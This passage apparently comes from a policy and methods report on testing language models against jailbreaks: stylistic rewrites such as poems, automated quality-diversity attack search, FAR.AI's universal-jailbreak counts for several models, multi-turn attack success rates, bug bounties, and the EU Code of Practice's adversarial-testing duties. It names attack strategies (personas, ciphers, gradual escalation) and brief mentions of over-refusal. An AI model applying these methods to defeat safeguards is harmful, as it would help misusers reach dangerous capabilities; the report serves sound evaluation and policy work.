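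*RefusalBench* (2026), which measures refusals of biology research prompts, adds the opposite control, a set of 15 dangerous prompts. A well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of them, which with only 15 prompts means all of them. Even a model that did so could still have a true failure rate of 18%, by a calculation explained below.

The benchmark's program for detecting refusals on this control reads only the first 600 characters of each answer, so it could count a harmful answer as a refusal if the harmful content comes later. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's models, Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence read a small sample of answers that five model judges had all labelled harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the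 harmful content.

If a paired test finds no gap, the tester can conclude that the tested styles, as written, made little difference on the requests used. The result is weak evidence about other styles, particularly if the developer knew in advance which ones the tester would use.

### Styles that developers haven't seen

A held-out style is a kind of rewriting that testers keep secret so that developers can't train against it. It has to differ enough from the public styles, because training a model against sonnets probably prepares it for limericks too. *DARWIN* (2026), a study that trains attackers and guard models against each other, separates its held-out attacks by how they work, not by their surface wording. It used 30 held-out strategies on 100 requests that were also absent from training, and kept the guard fixed throughout. It describes these attacks as unseen only in its own training,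 and the underlying model may have been exposed to similar ones earlier.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) offers some evidence that protection can carry over to new attacks. Its defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average after training on plain harmful requests alone. Adding human-written templates and machine-optimised strings to the training raised this only to 96.58%, and over-refusal was about 10% either way. However, these attacks usually keep the original wording of the request, so a request rewritten as a poem would be a harder test.

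The next choice is how many prompts to use. If a model's true failure rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 20 attempts,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

A model with no failures in 20 attempts could therefore still fail nearly 14% of the time.

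| Attempts, all without failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For larger samples, the rule of three, 3 ÷ n, is a good approximation. These limits apply only to prompts like those in the sample. For example, none of 20 poems succeeded against GPT-5 nano, but tales had an ASR of 38%.

The same calculation applies to the number of styles. If a model resists all five styles in a test, up to 45% of similar styles could still defeat it. If it resists all 30 styles in a larger test, the limit falls to 9.5%. Adding prompts in the same five styles would measure the model's resistance to those styles more precisely but wouldn't lower the 45% limit.

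A reasonable design would use 30 secret styles and 120 harmful requests. Each request would appear in ten of the styles, giving 40 requests per style and 1,200 rewritten prompts. The tester would pair each rewritten prompt with a harmless one in the same style, and would also run the plain versions of the 120 harmful and 120 harmless requests. That makes 2,640 prompts per model, slightly more than the 2,400 in the automated part of the poetry study. Forty requests are enough to detect a style that the model handles badly, because an attack that works one time in ten would succeed at least once in 40 tries 98.5% of the time.

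The 1,200 rewritten prompts wouldn't provide as much information as 1,200 independent ones, since a model that fails on one request in a style is more likely to fail on others. A standard approximation is

equivalent independent answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of answers per style and r is the correlation between answers in the same style. If r is 0.1, the 30-style design is worth about 245 independent answers, while 1,200 prompts in only five styles would be worth about 48. For a measured ASR of 10%, the margins of error would be 3.8 and 8.5 points. Treating all the answers as independent would give a misleading 1.7 points in both cases.

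Repeated requests create a similar problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases when estimating its margins. It also cites research finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. For the 30-style design, the tester should resample both whole styles and whole requests.

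No statistical method can make the 30 styles a random sample of every possible style, because nobody has a list to sample from. Testers should use writers from different backgrounds and include at least some styles that no language model proposed. If the model resisted all 30 styles, testers could say with 95% confidence that it would resist at least 90% of the styles that writers like these would produce. They would also need to define "resist" in advance, for instance as an attack success rate below a fixed limit, and allow for styles whose measured rate falls just below that limit by chance.

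Secrecy is also temporary, because the company that runs a closed model can keep any prompt testers send unless it has agreed not to. Testers should therefore replace used styles regularly, but keep some unchanged long enough to compare successive models.

### Automated search for varied attacks

A program can try many more prompts than people can write. But *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it may keep choosing the same kind of attack if it saves only the most successful one. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) addressed this with quality-diversity search, an evolutionary computing method that looks for many good solutions of different kinds.

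Rainbow Teaming uses a grid in which each cell pairs a risk category with an attack style and keeps the most effective prompt found so far. In each round, a language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to suit another, and a judge decides whether the new version should replace the current one. A filter removes rewrites that are too similar to the original. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), moving prompts between cells helps because an attack that works for criminal planning may work for hacking after small changes.

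Later methods changed what the program keeps and what it varies. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps many prompts per cell and produced 10,418 different prompts against one model, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) varies named strategies instead of editing the text directly. This covers a smaller range of attacks but makes it easier for a developer to see what worked. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* groups prompts by text similarity instead of using a grid.

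A grid-based method can cover only the categories its designer chose. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) searches a grid of 252 cells, which combines six strategies, six encodings and seven categories of harm. No cell is for verse, emotional tone or scholarly exercises, so even filling every cell would not show how the model handles them.

Some measures of coverage count the subjects of attacks rather than their styles. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) generates 20,000 candidate prompts for each safety policy and reports how many of 14 policies its attacks cover. It measures the diversity of the prompts separately. *T-MAP* (2026), which searches for attacks on AI agents, acknowledges that a well-filled grid isn't a definitive measure of diversity, and also compares the final prompts by their wording, their meaning and the actions they lead to.

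Success rates from a search can't be compared with those from a fixed set. The Gemma study calculates its rate using only the best attack its search found in each cell. It also counts harmful answers as successes even when they don't serve the original request.

A search for attacks can turn up answers that the judge scores wrongly as well as real weaknesses in the model, because both raise the score. In Franco's study, one model scored answers during each attack, and a panel of five others later checked the apparent successes. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of them, depending on the campaign. Testers should therefore recheck the results with judges that were not used in the search.

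If a search finds nothing, the tester can report only that this program found no successful attack with this budget and these categories. The rule of three doesn't apply, because each attempt depends on earlier ones and the program isn't sampling attacks at random. Search is more useful for finding weaknesses than for measuring how common they are. Once a search finds a weakness, the tester can write new examples of that kind of attack and run them as a paired set.

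### FAR.AI's test of combined techniques

FAR.AI used random sampling to test combinations of known attacks on four leading models in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and added a few of their own. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request, and 21 add something around it, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. Another 17 change the form of the content, for example by encoding it, and six are fixed follow-up messages. The team wrote its own versions because companies often block the exact wording of widely shared prompts.

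These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Combinations that worked on at least half of a domain's requests were tested on 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half of these were tested on the full set of 72. The three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak applied to this full set. The first screen would reject an attack with a 75% success rate about 3% of the time, so it probably rejected few universal jailbreaks.

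| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert's attacks and the random ones tended to succeed most often in the same combinations of domain and model. Across the ten combinations that involved a vulnerable model, the rank correlation between expert and random success rates was 0.93. This doesn't show that experts rarely find new weaknesses, because the expert could use only the 67 techniques and had to divide the attacks evenly among the 23 that carry a request.

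The average costs in the table are less precise than they look. Each is the total spending on model calls divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average of $24 for cyber attacks on Grok 4.5. But many of the jailbreaks are variations on one idea, and an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success, and adjusted for near-duplicates, which raised the figure to $206. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are useful for comparing models but don't show what a real attacker would pay.

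The $14,000 figure is a lower limit set by how far the random search went, so it doesn't measure how strong each model is. The same limit, $14,200, appears for Grok 4.5 in biology, where random search also found no universal jailbreak.

Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least this much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists, but their calculation supports a weaker claim. With no successes in 1,000 random combinations, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. At that rate, an attacker choosing at random would need about 333 attempts on average, but would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100. An attacker with good ideas might succeed sooner.

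Judge error is unlikely to explain the zeros. The automated judges missed about 24% of the answers that people labelled as jailbreaks, so they probably missed some attacks near the 75% threshold. But people also checked 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models and, after a review, found no successful jailbreaks.

A more important limitation is the range of attacks. The techniques include stories, role-play and unfinished documents for the model to complete, but the report doesn't mention verse or scholarly interpretation. The team left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers because running them on every request would have cost too much. The narrow but useful result is that none of 1,500 combinations of known techniques reliably unlocked any of the five domains in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

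### Attacks that adapt or continue over several turns

Franco's study tested some of these adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 and two other Anthropic models. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judges agreed.

| Kind of attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
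| One persuasive rewriting, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Automated search that uses the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

A tester who used only fixed templates would have concluded that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were almost impossible to jailbreak. The search succeeded on 5% of requests to Fable 5, which is consistent with FAR.AI's result. The search succeeded on only 0.6% of cybersecurity requests, and most of its successes were on subjects FAR.AI didn't test. FAR.AI also looked for attacks that work on most requests in a domain, while Franco counted individual successes.

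Feedback probably explains only part of the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks, though Franco considers it the main cause. For both Fable models, more than half of the search's successes came at its first step, when a language model had only written new versions of the particular request and feedback could not yet have helped much. Much of the advantage over templates may therefore come from rewording each request individually, as stylistic attacks do.

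Fable 5's rates are also low partly because it gave no answer to 44% of the attempts in the persuasion and search tests, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. The search succeeded on about 10% of answered attempts for both models. Testing harmless requests in the same styles would show whether Fable 5 leaves only harmful prompts unanswered or unusual prompts in general, but the study reports no such test.

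The newer Fable 5.1 did much worse against persuasion attacks than Fable 5. Franco used a different model to write the attacks on each version, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even so, one version's resistance to a type of attack is not good evidence that the next version will resist it.

Other developers' models show the same contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks. On *aiXamine*'s (2026) 100-point robustness scale, Grok 4.1 scored 99 against a set of known jailbreaks but 38 against an attack that revises its prompts after each refusal. Gemini 3 scored 95 and 20 on the same two tests, respectively. Claude 4.5 scored above 95 on both, so the drop is avoidable. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's tests also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

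In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all 15. Both authors work at Cisco, which sells AI security products and benefits if customers think models need extra protection. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
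|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Someone who chose a model by its single-turn score would prefer Gemini 3 Pro to Nova 2 Lite, even though Gemini 3 Pro did much worse on the multi-turn tests. Single-turn and multi-turn scores differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models.

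Attacks on the Nova models succeeded less often in the multi-turn test, which reveals a weakness in the comparison. If both tests had used the same requests, and an attacker could continue after a first refusal, extra turns should not have greatly reduced the share of requests that eventually succeeded. The report doesn't say that the requests were matched, and Cisco's researchers chose the prompts partly for their high success rates. The multi-turn score also counts individual attacks, which averaged nearly five per conversation, rather than conversations in which at least one attack worked. The gaps between the single-turn and multi-turn scores therefore combine the effect of conversation with other differences between the tests.

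The comparison between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast is cleaner because both were run on the same tests. Turning on reasoning reduced the multi-turn attack success rate from 88% to 43%. Testers should record such settings, because a result measured with one setting may be badly wrong for another.

The report's subtitle, which has closed models "collapse" under repeated attack, fairly describes Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, but eight of the models had a multi-turn ASR below 17%. Conley and Chang also don't report how often the labels agreed with human judgement. Their margins of error are probably too narrow because they treat attacks in the same conversation as independent.

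In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, the choice of model affected success rates much more than the attacker's strategy did. The five strategies were role-play, ambiguous context, reframing a refusal, splitting up the request and gradual escalation. Average success rates ranged only from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play, but within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart. Most models faced only five multi-turn attacks per category, which is too few to draw conclusions about particular subjects.

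A better multi-turn test would give the attacker a fresh conversation and a fixed number of turns for each harmful request. It would count the requests that succeed at least once and, as a control, allow as many separate single-turn attempts as there are turns. It should also include harmless conversations that develop in a similar way, because a model could score well by becoming more likely to refuse in any long conversation. If no attack succeeds, the tester can claim resistance only up to the number of turns tested.

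### Human red-teaming and bounties

People can invent a style that isn't in anyone's grid or list of techniques. The main difficulty is measuring how hard they tried.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about universal jailbreaks, Davies reported that expert red-teamers had broken every system they tested. But the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. Measuring this time is useful when every system eventually fails, because a success rate of 100% would hide that improvement. The time depends heavily on the attackers, so a report should also describe their experience, tools and prior knowledge of the model.

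A bounty pays outsiders for attacks that work, which attracts people with more varied skills than one company could employ. Gray Swan (2026) says more than 23,000 red-teamers take part in its online challenges, and it uses the attacks they find to develop benchmarks. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for its public tests itself and has published a conflict-of-interest policy.

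Bounties can still miss stylistic attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers who had submitted them to Anthropic's bounty programme or worked with the British and American government institutes. Nineteen of the 28 used ciphers. A prize for a universal jailbreak may favour such methods, because an attacker can apply the same cipher to any request but has to write a new poem each time. Organisers who want more varied attacks could offer separate prizes for styles nobody has submitted before, but they would need to check that each new style works differently from the others.

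Receiving few or no submissions for a jailbreak prize is weak evidence that a model is safe. The prize may have been too small, the rules may have excluded the best attacks, or few people may have taken part. Some people may also have found a jailbreak and not reported it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, even though companies can usually fix a problem once they know about it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds and reports such weaknesses, so he has direct experience of the problem and a stake in how it is solved.

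Organisers should publish the number of active participants, the hours they spent, the prizes and the subjects they attacked. If ten experienced people spent 200 hours trying new prose styles and found no jailbreaks, the organiser could say that this group failed within that time. The organiser couldn't calculate the model's maximum failure rate from this, because the attempts weren't a random sample.

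When a red-teamer succeeds, testers should find out how far the weakness extends. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each discovery into a reusable template for later tests. For a stylistic attack, developers could too easily train a model against a single template. Testers could instead ask several writers for new harmful and harmless examples in that style, then test the next model on both these and their plain versions.

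## What the EU Code of Practice requires of adversarial testing

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial tests that help identify and mitigate systemic risks. A law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), also lists duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks, deal with serious incidents, and ensure cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

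Article 55 doesn't specify which attacks to try or how well a model has to resist them, but the Code fills in some of the detail. The Code is voluntary, and a company may show that it complies with the Act in another way. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Still, the Code is the most detailed guide to what the Commission is likely to expect.

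### Duties and examples

Much of the Code consists of examples, which are easy to mistake for requirements. According to the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires, whereas "such as" and "e.g." introduce only illustrations.

| Part of the Code | What signatories have to do | What the text gives only as examples |
|---|---|---|
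| Measure 3.2 | Run state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing | Red-teaming, benchmarks, simulations |
| Measure 5.1 | Make safeguards sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure | Jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks |
| Appendix 3.1 | Make evaluations valid and reproducible | Large samples, varied conditions, checks on labelling |
| Appendix 3.2 | At least match the skill of the relevant misusers at drawing out what the model can do | Prompt engineering, fine-tuning |
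| Appendix 3.3 | Test how well safeguards work, including under attack | Jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks |
| Appendix 3.4 | Give qualified testers enough time, access and resources | At least 20 business days |
| Appendix 3.5 | Use independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions | A public call for evaluators |
| Measure 3.5 | Monitor the model after release and give outside evaluators free access | Bug bounties, reporting channels, monitoring of public forums |
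| Measure 7.3 | Report methods, results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Completions and records of longer tasks |

Measure 3.2 therefore requires signatories to do open-ended testing, but not to have a red team. The testing is meant to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's capabilities and properties that nobody designed. A model that refuses a request in prose but answers it in verse is behaving unexpectedly, so a search for such failures would fit the measure well. But a team could also spend all its open-ended testing on the model's use of software tools and never vary the style of a prompt.

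The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond "best practice", the methods that developers already accept. A developer therefore can't defend a narrow test just because its competitors run the same one. Signatories must also gather information relevant to each risk and use it to design their evaluations. The Code gives literature reviews only as an example of how to do this, but a company that looked even briefly for published jailbreaks would have found the poetry study soon after November 2025.

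### How far safeguards have to resist attack

Appendix 3.3 is the most important passage for stylistic attacks. It ties the breadth and depth of testing to how much the developer's case for releasing the model depends on its safeguards.

If a developer argues that its model has too little knowledge of chemistry to help anyone make a nerve agent, jailbreak tests would add little, and the best evidence would come from testing the model with its safeguards removed. A developer that concedes its model has the knowledge but argues that it will refuse to share it needs much broader tests, because that argument fails if the model refuses only bluntly worded requests.

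The tests must also account for whether anyone has already circumvented the safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. Published attacks on the second developer's models are therefore relevant evidence, even if the exact prompts no longer work.

Appendix 3.2 adds that testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario. This requirement mainly concerns a model's capabilities, but it also covers its tendencies and applies to every evaluation in the full risk assessment. Using software to turn prompts into verse takes very little skill, so a tester who tried only plain prompts would be assuming an attacker less resourceful than almost any real one.

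The Code also requires external validity, which means that a test result must be a reasonable proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. A developer can show this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions and how diverse the test environment is. Near-identical requests that openly announce a crime would be a poor proxy for requests from people who hide their aims.

Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test itself. One of the glossary's examples is rerunning evaluations while varying "the strength of prompts", the closest the Code comes to mentioning style. The phrase could cover a change from blunt prose to a theological dispute, but it could equally mean more insistent prompts or more detailed instructions. Another example is reporting how often human labellers agree, which neither the poetry study nor the humanities benchmark did.

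Together, these passages make it hard to justify testing only plain prompts if a developer relies on refusals to block access to a dangerous capability. But this argument depends on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", which the developer is the first to interpret. A company might reasonably argue that its output filter blocks instructions for making a weapon, whatever the style of the request, and that testing a few styles is enough to confirm this.

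Robustness also depends on how a company releases its model, which Measure 5.1 requires signatories to take into account. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who can retrain one can remove its refusals. Good resistance to jailbreaks written as poems would therefore do little to make such a model safe. Its developer would need to rely more on the model's lack of dangerous knowledge, or not release it openly.

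### Time, access and protection for testers

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the relevant risk. Suggested evidence includes a relevant doctorate, having developed a well-known evaluation method, or three years' experience. A team of chemists and machine-learning engineers would qualify but might not be the best group to invent jailbreaks in unfamiliar genres, so a signatory could also add writers.

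The testing team should have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, if one exists, and access to its internal states where appropriate. For stylistic attacks, testers could compare the answer to a disguised request with the answer from the least-safeguarded version. If both are useless, the jailbreak added little risk. Testers could also check whether the model's internal states represented the request as harmful before it complied. The suggested 20 business days for testing applies to most risks and methods, so it is a rough guide rather than a fixed minimum.

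Signatories must also have external evaluators assess the model before release. The evaluators must be financially independent of the developer and reach their conclusions free from its control. Signatories can skip this step if the model qualifies as similarly safe to an existing one, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluators. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

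The Code helps protect secret styles by barring signatories from storing or analysing these evaluators' prompts and answers without their express permission. Measure 3.5 separately forbids training on them without permission. An outside evaluator could therefore test successive models with the same secret poems, with much less risk that the developer had trained on them in between.

After release, signatories should give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories promise not to retaliate against them in court or by technical means such as blocking their accounts. In return, the evaluators mustn't disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They also have to follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication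 by more than 30 business days. A longer delay is possible in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

These protections may not cover everyone who finds a jailbreak. The measure describes evaluators whom the company selects using published criteria. A university group that tests a model through an ordinary customer account, as the poetry team seems to have done, can't be sure it has the same protection.

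### What developers report

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules. The AI Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it receives a shorter one first. Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all evaluation results that help explain the systemic risks, along with the tasks, the scoring method and how testers drew out the model's abilities. The report must also describe the safeguards, explain how they meet Measure 5.1 and state their limitations.

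That is enough for a careful reader to notice if a developer tried only templates and ciphers. The random samples are less helpful. If a tenth of the prompts in an evaluation use unfamiliar styles, the chance that at least one of five random samples does so is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 ≈ 0.41.

More often than not, the samples would include no such prompts even though the developer had used them. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need to do so to judge how varied the prompts were.

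Signatories have to update a model's report if new developments materially undermine the external validity of their evaluations, or if there are other reasonable grounds to doubt their case for releasing the model. A newly discovered jailbreak style that gets the model to answer weapons requests it would otherwise refuse could meet this condition, but one that works only on requests for libel probably wouldn't, because the report is about systemic risks. Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

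Outsiders see much less, because signatories publish summaries of their reports only if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Keeping working prompts private is sensible, but a company could name the kinds of rewriting it tested without helping attackers much.

### No named styles and no pass mark

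The Code names only two kinds of attack in its passages on safeguards, jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, and gives both as examples. It does not list jailbreak types or require variation in tone, genre, language or number of turns. Its definition of harmful manipulation mentions influence over several turns, but this refers to what a model might do to people, not to attacks on the model.

The Code sets no maximum attack success rate. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory defines its own levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and explains which levels are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for evaluation errors and for the possibility that someone gets around its safeguards. Two companies could therefore observe the same success rate, reach different decisions, and both comply with the Code.

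The Code also sets no limit on over-refusal. Its opening recitals encourage methods that reduce a specific danger while preserving useful abilities, such as keeping a model helpful with medicine but not with biological weapons. But a developer could meet the robustness requirement with a model that also refuses harmless poems.

Some of these omissions are deliberate. The second draft contained numerical performance indicators, such as the share of effort that companies should spend on certain work. The independent experts who chaired the drafting removed them from the third. According to the European Commission's third draft, the indicators were vulnerable to "specification gaming", meaning that a company could hit the number without achieving what it was supposed to measure. A fixed pass mark on a known set of jailbreaks would have the same weakness, and a list of named styles would soon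 be out of date.

These are good reasons not to list poems in a legal document, but weaker reasons to omit any general duty to vary the form of harmful requests, since such a duty wouldn't go out of date when a new style appeared.

### The exemption for similar models

Appendix 2 reduces a signatory's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The exemption applies separately to each systemic risk, and the new model has to meet three conditions:

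- the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk;
- the developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

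A model that meets these conditions doesn't need outside evaluation before or after release. If it meets them for every systemic risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates and the public summary. The developer must still have robust safeguards.

A model with a weakness to one jailbreak style could still qualify for the exemption. For example, a developer might release a cheaper version of an existing model that does slightly worse on tests of biology and hacking and refuses every plain request. But retraining has made it more willing to answer harmful requests written in bureaucratic prose. The capability benchmarks wouldn't detect this, because they measure what the model can do, not what it refuses. The third condition wouldn't necessarily help either, since it covers known differences and the developer hasn't tested that style. An outside evaluator might have found the weakness,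 but the exemption means the developer doesn't have to hire one.

Franco's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 suggest that resistance to persuasion can fall from one version to the next, though nothing indicates that Anthropic used the exemption for Fable 5.1.

The reference model may also have the weakness. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as a reference even if it hasn't gone through the Code's full risk assessment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was on the market by then, and it gave unsafe answers to all 20 hand-written poems, which covered the Code's four systemic risks. Google could use it as a reference only if there were no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks were unacceptable. The poem results don't establish whether such grounds exist, because nobody measured how much the answers would help an attacker.

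The exemption is risky when the reference model is acceptable only because of its safeguards. If the reference model is acceptable because it lacks dangerous knowledge, a similar model that answers harmful requests written as poems poses little threat. Developers must leave a safety margin for errors in the comparison. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped, which is a long time to leave a known weakness without outside testing.

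### What changed after March 2025

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the code's first draft, from November 2024, already proposed outside testing. The second draft, from December, required thorough documentation of adversarial tests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The third draft followed on 11 March 2025. About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the process, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

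The final text of July 2025 is stronger than the third draft in one important way and weaker in several others.

| Subject | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | State-of-the-art and proportionate to the risk | Appropriate, and sufficiently robust under pressure such as jailbreaking |
| Open-ended work | Red-teaming with experts or lay people from civil society and academia, where appropriate | Open-ended testing, with no particular participants |
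| Secret tests | Test sets held by independent third parties, as an example for the highest risks | Keeping test data out of training, as an example |
| Languages | Best efforts to cover all major European languages, as an example | No mention |
| Longest normal delay before outsiders publish | 30 days | 30 business days |

The third draft's commitment on safeguards didn't mention jailbreaking. The draft's recitals recommended continuously checking robustness through human and automated red-teaming, but recitals only help to interpret duties. Putting robustness into Measure 5.1 gives the AI Office a much firmer basis for questioning a developer whose refusals fail under attack.

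The changes to testing methods have the opposite effect, because they remove three items that were in the draft. Open-ended red-teaming would have brought in people from outside the usual technical teams, who may be more likely to try an unfamiliar genre. The example of test sets held by third parties resembled the idea of a held-out style. Language coverage also matters because refusal training is often weaker outside English. Two of the three items were only examples in the draft, so the removals took away more guidance than obligations.

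The exemption for similar models became broader in some respects. The draft let developers reuse earlier risk analysis for a narrow category of models made directly from a safe original, for instance by compressing or fine-tuning it. This category excluded any model whose developer had made changes that could foreseeably weaken its safeguards. The chairs said they kept it narrow because a loose definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole", and they asked for critical feedback. The draft's separate, wider exemption from outside assessment didn't require the new model to come from the old one.

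The final text uses one concept of similarity for both purposes and doesn't require one model to derive from the other. It also dropped the draft's condition that nobody had shown the reference model to have "material safety or security flaws". The new condition is that there should be no reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable, which gives developers more room to argue that a known jailbreak doesn't matter. But the final text also added the safety margin and the six-month deadline.

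The third draft of the Code called for larger companies to share evaluation tools and good practice, but not test data that could leak into training sets or help attackers. In its comments on the draft, *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face called the discouragement of sharing a disappointing shift and argued that open exchange improves safety research. Other developers can't test for a new style of rewriting they haven't heard of, but a prompt that every developer has seen is no longer a good test. Sharing a description of the style while keeping the prompts secret would address most of both concerns. The final text has no separate measure on sharing, only a recital that recognises its advantages.

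### Whether any developer meets the standard

Galisai and colleagues' results on the humanities benchmark they built don't support their suggestion that probably no provider meets the EU's requirements for robustness. The Code sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so an average of about 55% isn't a breach in itself. More importantly, the Code requires safeguards to keep systemic risks acceptable, and most of the benchmark's prompts concern defamation, financial advice and other subjects far from the Code's four risks.

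Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no unsafe answers on indiscriminate weapons, the hazard that best fits those risks. The sample was too small to prove that they meet the standard, but the result isn't evidence that they fail it.

The same prompts usually succeeded against some other models, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large. This raises questions about their developers' compliance but doesn't establish a breach. A model too weak to give an attacker useful help could be acceptable despite poor refusals, and the benchmark didn't measure how useful the answers were. It also didn't test safeguards such as monitoring accounts over time.

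FAR.AI's July 2026 tests are better evidence about compliance because they used clearly harmful requests about weapons and cyber attacks. They found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If xAI or Google relies on refusals to prevent access to dangerous capabilities, these results give the AI Office strong reason to ask how that company's safeguards meet Measure 5.1. The results also suggest that the measure is possible to meet, at least for known kinds of attack.

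### Signatories and public system cards

According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, leading AI labs have signed the Code's safety and security chapter, which covers adversarial testing. By August 2025, the signatories of the whole Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, Article 55 still applies and Meta must show that it complies in another way.

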